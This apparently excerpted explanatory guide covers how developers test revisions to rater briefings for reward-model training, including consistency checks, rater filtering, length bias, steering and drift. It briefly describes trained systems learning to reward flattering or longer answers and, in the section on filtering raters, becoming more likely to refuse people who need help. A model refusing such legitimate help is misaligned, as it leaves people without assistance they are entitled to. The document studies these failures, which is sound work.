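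Reversing the labels of close pairs did the most damage. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, 40% of the smaller model's preferences flipped if the reversals were all on the closest pairs, compared with 23% if they were all on the clearest pairs. Labels on close pairs are also the most likely to change under a new briefing, so the developer should compare its two models pair by pair, checking which answer each prefers and by how much.

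People should then read the pairs on which the models disagree most. Software can help them find patterns. Movva and colleagues' method identifies how answers differ, has an AI model describe each difference, and estimates how well each difference predicts raters' choices when length is held constant. On Chatbot Arena, for example, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's data, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered that chance by 14 points.

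*Feedback Forensics* (2025) puts such results for different datasets side by side in a table and gives the largest difference for each trait. A developer could do the same for two briefings. If a rule against empty praise has mostly made raters choose shorter answers, the table would make that obvious.

Movva and colleagues warn that these patterns are associations. In a randomized pilot, the briefing causes any real difference between the groups, but the software could still mislabel that difference. For example, flattering answers may also be longer or contain more exclamation marks, and raters may be reacting to those features rather than to the flattery.

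### Why a changed share isn't enough

A rise from 60% to 65% in the share of votes for the less flattering answer shows that the rewrite changed raters' choices, but not that it improved them. The extra votes could come from raters who spotted unfounded praise, or from raters who now mistrust any kindness.

A briefing can make raters agree more often while making them less accurate. If raters choose independently between two answers and 70% choose correctly, two of them agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If a misleading rule then leads 90% of them to choose the wrong answer, agreement rises to 82%. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) found near-perfect agreement when people labelled the same tweet within a minute of each other, and recommends shared online sessions. But people who work together may influence one another, so their agreement doesn't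 prove that their labels are accurate.

The developer needs a standard that doesn't depend on either briefing. For questions of fact, it can use pairs with known answers, like the ones it uses as check questions. These should include some hard cases, since a rule can help raters catch obvious errors but cause them to make mistakes on subtle ones.

Checking how the advice turned out for users is a more realistic test, but slower. The developer could let each reward model pick answers for a random group of users, then ask those users a week later whether the advice worked. Asking whether they liked the answer would again favor flattering answers. Outcomes depend on much besides the answer, so the test needs many users.

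Expert review is a faster test. Experts need only judge a sample of the pairs on which the two groups' majorities differ, and they shouldn't know which briefing produced which majority. If they agree with the new briefing's raters on 90 of 150 such pairs, that is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 52% to 68%, which is reasonable evidence for the new version. Some majorities will differ by chance, which pulls the figure towards 50%.

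The test of a briefing also has to fit the raters' role, in the sense Coyne describes. If raters apply the company's standard, its designers can serve as the experts. If raters represent the public, no expert can declare their values wrong, so the developer can check only whether the briefing gave them accurate information and whether their answers depend on incidental wording.

### Testing whether raters have a stable opinion

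If raters have no settled opinion, changing the briefing may just replace one arbitrary answer with another. Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but answers anyway. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artifact comes from a flaw in the task or a misreading of it. A genuine preference reflects the rater's own values or tastes, though these may not be fully formed.

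In PRISM, where participants scored answers from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical answers at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

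These figures describe ratings that were already inconsistent, so they don't show that genuine preferences are rare. The researchers also assigned the types partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to the same prompt, so the greeting may have scored 10 beside a better answer and 100 beside a worse one.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest four tests of consistency that a developer could build into a pilot:

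| Test | What changes | What an inconsistent rater may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | Only the time | Any real preference |
| Framing | The wording, but not the meaning | A preference that doesn't depend on surface details |
| Order | Which answer comes first | Care in reading both answers |
| Cross-item | The example, but not the value at stake | A settled position on that value |

Repeating items costs little. In the researchers' example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend leaving at least 20 other items between repeats and collecting 15 to 20 repeats before judging an individual rater. A pilot with 30 judgments per rater has room for only one or two repeats each, but the combined repeats from 120 raters are enough to compare the two briefings.

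### What happens when developers drop inconsistent raters

When Ghafouri and colleagues left out the most inconsistent raters and 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm reversed, they were using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm, using labels on which three AI models agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

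inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores)

The random sets contained as many scores as the theme. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores varied as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts, while a low ratio means they varied less within the theme.

The paper reports that filtering out the most inconsistent raters also moved average scores by 13.2 points. In its detailed results, however, 13.19 points is the gap between the average scores of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves supplied the same number of scores, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Either way, filtering raises the average, because the more consistent raters judged prompts more harmful.

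Filtering on this measure could remove good raters, because prompts about self-harm aren't all equally harmful. One in the dataset asks which household items people misuse, so that the user can avoid the risks. A rater who scores that prompt at 10 and a request for a method at 95 is making a sensible distinction, but the measure may count them as less consistent than someone who scores both at 90. Removing the first rater would make the ratings look more reliable, but it would also make the trained system more likely to refuse people who need help.

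Ghafouri and colleagues accept that filtering can discard valid judgments, and they leave open whether it produces better reward models. Before excluding suspected raters, developers should repeat identical items to check their consistency and ask them to explain their ratings. They can then train one reward model with the excluded ratings and one without, and compare both against an independent measure. If the raters represent the public, developers should keep their ratings.

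### Comparing what raters profess with what they reward

Raters can give consistent answers without applying the standard they say they follow. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for this mismatch in PRISM. Its 1,396 participants scored the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity before seeing any answers, then rated 29,347 answers. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt and estimated how many rating points were associated with each measurable feature, controlling for the other features, the model and the answer's position on the screen.

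Length had the strongest association, although the survey hadn't asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. Cautious phrases were associated with only 0.05 more points, even though participants had scored the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average.

People who prized a quality gave little or no extra weight to the text feature meant to capture it, but the features were crude. The one for factuality counted numbers and capitalized words. When Chen and colleagues also measured the qualities by other participants' opinions of each model, the stated priorities did match the ratings. People who prized creativity, for instance, tended to favor models that others found creative. Part of the mismatch therefore came from how the researchers had measured the qualities, rather than from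 people not knowing what they want.

To check its raters, a developer should have people judge the qualities of the answers. After reading the briefing, raters rank which qualities matter most. Independent checkers, who haven't seen the ratings, mark the more accurate answer in each pair. The developer then separates the pairs in which the more accurate answer is longer from those in which it is shorter.

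Suppose raters say they put accuracy first, but they choose the accurate answer 80% of the time when it's longer and only 45% when it's shorter. If the errors are about equally serious in both sets, length is overriding their stated standard. Asking them to mark errors before they choose might help, and the developer can test that in another pilot.

Raters' written reasons are unlikely to reveal the problem. The reasons PRISM participants gave matched their impressions of an answer far more closely than its measured features, and longer answers seemed more factual to them. A rater who rewards length may sincerely believe they're rewarding accuracy. Specific comments were more useful, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations did give length less weight.

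This check works only for groups of raters. PRISM participants had a median of six conversations each, and estimates of their personal weights from two halves of those conversations had a correlation of only 0.02, which is too unstable to justify dismissing anyone. Participants were also rating by their own taste, so raters with a written standard may follow their stated priorities more closely.

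### Signs of steering

Suppose a developer adds "The new version is more honest about uncertainty" to its briefing. Raters may then guess that any hedged answer comes from the new version and favor it. The new version's share of choices rises from 50% to 56%, which looks like progress.

The developer should look at pairs in which the plain answer is correct and the hedged one isn't. If raters now choose the hedged answer more often in these pairs too, the new sentence is steering them. Another sign is a change in their choices on pairs the sentence shouldn't affect, such as two recipes that express no doubt. The evidence is stronger still if blind expert reviewers don't share the raters' new preference.

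To find which part of the briefing produced the new version's lead, the developer can add a third group whose briefing explains when uncertainty is useful but doesn't mention the new version. If the lead disappears in that group, the mention caused it. If the lead remains and experts agree with it, raters probably needed the explanation.

### Signs of drift after a revision

Comparing ratings before and after a revised briefing can mislead, because raters change anyway. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) follows people who each labelled 200 images in one session. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. If a new briefing had arrived at that point, it would have seemed to cause the decline. Another person passed eight of ten attention checks but still declined in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked these people because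 their accuracy changed so clearly, which means the cases don't show how common such changes are.

Repeated items don't always reveal drift either. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled whether they found uses of a common sentence pattern in research papers annoying. One of them gave the same label on 67 of 80 hidden repeats, but the share of sentences from 2026 papers that this person called annoying rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day.

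Hiring more raters won't cancel out a shift they share. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 20% of ratings come from people whose preferences have moved by 15 percentage points, which moves the overall share by 3 points whether there are a thousand ratings or a million. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that long exposure to distressing material could cause such a shift, but they haven't tested this. They suggest looking for raters who change together and for sudden jumps when the guide or the system changes.

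To separate drift from the effect of a revision, the developer can leave a random tenth of raters on the old briefing for a few weeks. If raters on the new briefing go from choosing the less flattering answer 60% of the time to 67%, while those on the old one go from 60% to 63%, the revision accounts for about 4 points of the rise and something else accounts for the other 3. The developer should look at new recruits separately, since experienced raters may keep applying the old rule.

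*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* recommends having everyone label a small fixed set of items at the start of each batch. It also warns that agreement over a whole project can look high even when the last batches are very poor, so developers should calculate it for each batch.

When a rule changes, the correct labels for a fixed set can change too. The two people who labelled medical papers for *PrionNER* (2026) didn't mark "brain" as a body part at first, then revised the guideline and had to update their earlier labels. A developer that changes its rule on praise should have its designers judge the fixed pairs again before using them to measure drift. Otherwise, the raters who learned the new rule fastest will seem to have drifted the most.
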